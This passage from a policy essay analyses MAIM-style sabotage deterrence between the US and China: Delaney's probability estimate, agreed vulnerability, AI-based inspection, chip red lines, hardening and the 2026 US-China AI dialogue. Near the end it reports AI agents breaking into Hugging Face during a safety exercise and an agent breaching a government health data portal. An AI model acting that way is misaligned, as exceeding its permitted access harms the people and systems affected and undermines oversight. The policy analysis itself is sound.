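| Outcome | Chance if the last step is 60% | Chance if the last step is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% | 28% |
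| China causes the delay, and the United States races on | 17% | 29% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% | 13% |

Better protection raises the probability of continued racing under attack from 17 to 29 per cent. China would also have the most reason to try something more violent in that outcome. Abecassis's exercises resemble this outcome, since players lost time to sabotage and carried on, but a few games are a weak basis for lowering Delaney's figure.

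### What the 25 per cent leaves out

Delaney describes his result, 25 per cent, as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But he defines the second step as including a delay of that length, so the chance of such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down.

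It also leaves out the case that MAIM's proponents would most like to see, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never has to launch one. Delaney recognises this possibility, writing that if the American government expected to be attacked and to back down, its best strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". The word "visibly" allows for a secret race as well as for restraint, so a forecast that included this case would need to separate the two.

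Changing the estimate for one step while leaving the others fixed can also mislead. Good defences might lower the probability of the second step as well as the third, because attacks would be less likely to cause a six-month delay. If the second fell to 40 per cent and the third to 30, the chance of all three steps happening would be about 8 per cent. Delaney notes that China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly.

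Delaney multiplies the probabilities of the steps on the assumption that the steps are largely independent. Multiplication doesn't require independence if each probability takes full account of the earlier steps, but people often find that hard. For example, suppose the United States is equally likely to be determined or hesitant. Against a determined United States, China has a 40 per cent chance of attacking effectively and a 30 per cent chance of then making it back down. Against a hesitant one, the chances are 80 and 90 per cent. Each of these two steps averages 60 per cent, as in Delaney's estimate. But effective attacks happen mostly when the United States is hesitant, so it backs down after 70 per cent of them. This raises the chance of all three steps to about 29 per cent.

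Modest disagreements over Delaney's figures matter more than this. Lowering each figure by ten percentage points gives a result of 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. He discussed the IAPS essay with people on different sides, including Abecassis and Khoja, but stresses that the views are his own and that others disagree on many particulars. Nobody can check his numbers against a run of similar events, the way meteorologists can check rain forecasts.

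The estimate is still useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who accepts Delaney's first two figures but expects the United States to keep racing from protected sites can calculate how much that changes the result. But the three steps do not show how much of that protection would be caused by an organised threat.

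## Proposed remedies and what each does to the incentive to hide

Delaney's estimate assumes a threat of sabotage, but states could change the terms of that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree to leave their AI projects exposed. Mazarr wants the United States to protect its own projects and promise not to attack anyone else's.

In the worked example from the formal models, a hidden project was worth 8 to a government when the prize was 100 and hiding doubled the cost. Such remedies could remove that gain by raising rivals' chance of stopping a hidden project from 40 to 50 per cent, or by cutting the prize to about 83. The government would also stay in the open if it could gain more than 8 from an open project that respected the red line.

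### A promise to stay exposed

The model for agreed vulnerability is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Each feared that if the other could shoot down incoming missiles, it might strike first and rely on its defences to stop the retaliation. The treaty let each country defend two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Both countries had well over a thousand long-range missiles, so neither could expect to block a retaliatory attack.

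The two governments checked on each other mainly with their own satellites. The treaty banned interfering with those satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. Missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying AI projects. They think even rumours of such work could alarm a rival. Khoja, who defended MAIM in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, goes further and suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised even if AI development came to need less centralisation. They might also agree to share information on how much computing power they have, where it is and what it is used for.

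A promise not to harden is worth little unless rivals can check it. If one state leaves its project exposed while the other secretly protects its own, the state that cheats is more likely to finish its project and can still sabotage its rival's. Hendrycks and his co-authors object to a voluntary halt in AI development for much the same reason. Without verification, they write, each side would fear that the other was working in secret, and would carry on with its own development.

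Some kinds of hardening would be fairly easy to check. Satellites can detect excavation and air defences, though they may not reveal what a tunnel is for. Cybersecurity and staff vetting are much harder to observe. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A rival could treat its continued access as evidence that security remained weak, but if it lost that access, it couldn't tell whether the other side had broken its promise or a routine software update had fixed the flaw.

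The ABM Treaty also required a party to give six months' notice before leaving. That was ample warning because a national missile defence took years to build, but an intelligence recursion might finish within six months. Agreed vulnerability would therefore work better against slow, visible measures, such as burying data centres, than against a developer that secretly changed what it was doing inside a known data centre.

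Centralising compute would also make a country vulnerable to every enemy with drones or missiles, including those that had signed no agreement, because most of its AI chips would be in a few exposed places. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres show that an enemy may have reasons to strike that are unrelated to superintelligence.

### Inspection under threat

Human inspectors could check what satellites cannot see, but they might also learn military or commercial secrets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems instead. A system would analyse code and commands at the site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. The owner could then delete the system and everything it had read.

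They call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would need to trust the same software. The owner would want proof that it couldn't leak secrets, and the rival would want proof that the owner hadn't found a way to make it approve a forbidden project. The software would examine only sites the owner had declared. Even so, hiding a recursion inside a known data centre, currently the cheapest way to hide one, would become much harder. Developers would have to build secret sites instead, which would cost more and carry a greater risk of discovery.

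A threatened state has more reason to accept inspection if its rivals spare the projects that pass. Suppose an open project without a recursion would cost a government 20 and success would be worth 40, while hiding a recursion would have an expected net value of 8. If passing inspection cut the chance of sabotage to 10 per cent, the open project's expected net value would be 16. If rivals still sabotaged 40 per cent of the projects that passed, it would be only 4, and the government would do better to hide.

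A rival therefore has to make its promise of restraint as believable as its threat. The promise may be harder to prove, because a saboteur who can disguise an attack as an engineering fault can break it with little risk of discovery. Abecassis recommends research on combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that states will share the benefits of AI. In the example, if sharing raised the value of success from 40 to 50, the open project would be worth 10 even with a 40 per cent chance of sabotage, slightly more than hiding.

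Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch, through which states would stop a project together rather than sabotage it separately. In his analysis for IAPS, Delaney adds that checks would reduce the pressure to race. Without them, each state might break the agreement first for fear that its rival was about to.

Distrust could still prevent inspections that would benefit both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. They turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability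 "as being a trap". They would probably be even more suspicious of a demand for inspection backed by a threat of sabotage.

### Drawing the line at chips

States could make inspection less demanding by choosing a red line that outsiders can observe. Abecassis considers moving the line from automated research to the development of AI models capable of such research, but he sees several problems. AI models tend to improve at many tasks together, so almost any leading programming model might bring its developer closer to the line. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also improve a model further after training.

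This is why he prefers red lines at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Deterrence would then aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of interrupting it near the end. A developer would struggle to hide a new source of advanced chips because so few companies can make them. But a limit on production would not cover chips that developers already own, and researchers may be unable to trace about a million of those.

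Limiting how much computing power developers can concentrate at one site could make their data centres harder to detect. Suppose states allowed no AI data centre larger than 10 megawatts (MW). A developer with 100 MW of chips could comply by dividing them among ten sites, each near the size at which satellite searches start to miss data centres in public tests. The rule would hinder the training of very large models, since linked training sites would probably each need more than 10 MW. It would do much less to stop AI agents, which could run in even smaller buildings. States would therefore also need to limit a developer's total computing power.

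States would also have to tighten the limit regularly as efficiency improved. If they announced the limit long before enforcing it, developers would have a reason to stockpile chips, much as the threat of sabotage gives developers a reason to finish early.

China has particular reason to object to a red line at chip production. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. Four days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Freezing chip production at current levels would preserve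 that gap. China might accept limits only if the United States gave up some of its computing power.

### Protecting projects so that attacks fail

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. He says nuclear forces that could survive a first strike kept the Cold War from becoming open war, and he wants an equivalent for AI. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, harden other parts, defend them against physical and virtual attack, and keep spare capacity.

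The ABM Treaty is compatible with this account of the Cold War. It left cities exposed, while the superpowers went on hiding submarines and putting missiles in hardened silos. Protecting a missile force was stabilising because it guaranteed retaliation, whereas protecting a whole country could have let its government start a war and escape the consequences. Both sides in the argument about MAIM can therefore cite the nuclear precedent, because they disagree about whether protecting an AI project would be more like protecting a missile force or protecting a country.

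MAIM's supporters would see it as more like the shield, since the project's owner might use superintelligence to escape retaliation altogether. Mazarr expects the advantages of AI to arrive too gradually and unevenly for that, in which case a rival could tolerate a protected project. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a saboteur would need to hit far fewer targets if the most dangerous work depended on one or two large data centres.

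In the earlier example of an attack on suspicion, a government would lose 100 if its rival succeeded and 20 by attacking. If defences cut the chance that an attack succeeds from 80 to 15 per cent, the expected benefit of attacking falls from 80 to 15, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so the government holds back. If it instead expects to lose 300 because its rival would dominate it, the expected benefit is 45 even with the defences in place, so it attacks. Hardening thus discourages attacks at the stakes Mazarr expects, but may not at the higher stakes Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

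Besides defences, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and that they cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI and to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. If both governments followed this advice, each would hide part of its AI industry while trying to find out what the other was hiding.

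Much of his plan is unrelated to hiding data centres. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate incidents, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or an AI system causing harm on its own. Better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training would help against these. Supporters of MAIM could accept most of these measures, since helping a hospital or power grid recover quickly from an attack does not make a secret AI project harder to stop.

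Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would add ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it.

This approach could reduce hiding and racing by making losing less frightening. In the worked example, fear of losing to a rival was enough to make a government hide a project it would otherwise have given up. The United States would therefore benefit if China also believed it could survive an American success, because China would then have less reason to run a secret project or sabotage an American one.

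### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Concealment | Dispersal | Hardening | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed vulnerability | Little effect without inspections | Falls if states agree to centralise compute | Burial falls, but cybersecurity is hard to check | Falls if each side trusts the other, but a successful cheat gains more |
| Inspection | Falls at known sites, though some work may move to secret ones | May rise, since many small sites are harder to inspect | Falls if rivals spare projects that pass, but may rise if owners fear that inspectors will choose targets | Falls if inspections show that nobody is racing |
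| Earlier red lines | Falls for new chips, but existing chips may escape | Rises if the limit applies to each site | Falls for projects that stay below the line | Rises before the limit takes effect, then falls |
| Resilience and restraint | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls if governments expect to survive losing |

No remedy clearly reduces all four responses. Inspection comes closest, provided that rivals leave compliant projects alone. Resilience would increase concealment, dispersal and hardening, which its supporters would welcome. These would do less harm if states had stopped planning to sabotage one another, but they would make it much harder to return to MAIM if Mazarr is wrong about the pace of AI.

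In his essay for IAPS, Delaney shows how much policy depends on which outcome people prefer. Those who favour MAIM over an American race might build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. They might also not pursue security level 5, the highest level for AI companies, so that rivals could see into American projects and stop them without missiles. He adds that they could make China more concerned about a race to superintelligence, and prepare contingency plans in case leaders suddenly decided to halt a rival's project.

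Those who favour an American lead might harden data centres in advance, invest in distributed training and credibly threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Delaney also suggests that they convince China that the United States doesn't intend to crush it. This would be difficult because China could see the new defences and hear the threats long before it could test the promise. He mentions designing American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that safeguard, but thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a constraint.

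A government can't follow both lists, because one leaves security gaps that the other would close. Delaney traces the choice between them to disagreements about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how much to value a future shared with China.

Delaney finds some policies that suit both camps. Governments could fund research on verification, which would give them the means to enforce a pause if they wanted one. Progress on AI safety would shorten the pause they needed. He also wants the American government to become more aware of AI's risks and monitor companies' research more closely. That could make hiding less of a problem too, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't reassure a rival about them.

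### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to keep exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Neither announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions sabotage of AI projects, limits on hardening or a red line for AI research.

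On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

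Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a company could automate all its AI research without breaking it.

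The incident channel might still help prevent one kind of mistake that worries MAIM's critics. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If runaway American agents damaged a Chinese data centre, China might take the accident for sabotage and retaliate. A prompt warning could prevent this if China believed it.

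Experts who spoke to VOA expect the channel to deal mainly with such accidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also includes deliberate attacks that use AI, a category broad enough to cover some sabotage of AI projects, but neither government has publicly adopted her definition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan.

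A rival would also learn something about the project involved from every warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which incidents to report abroad. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A government that feared sabotage would have a strong reason to set a high threshold for reporting, since an account of how an AI system escaped its controls could show an attacker where those controls were weak.
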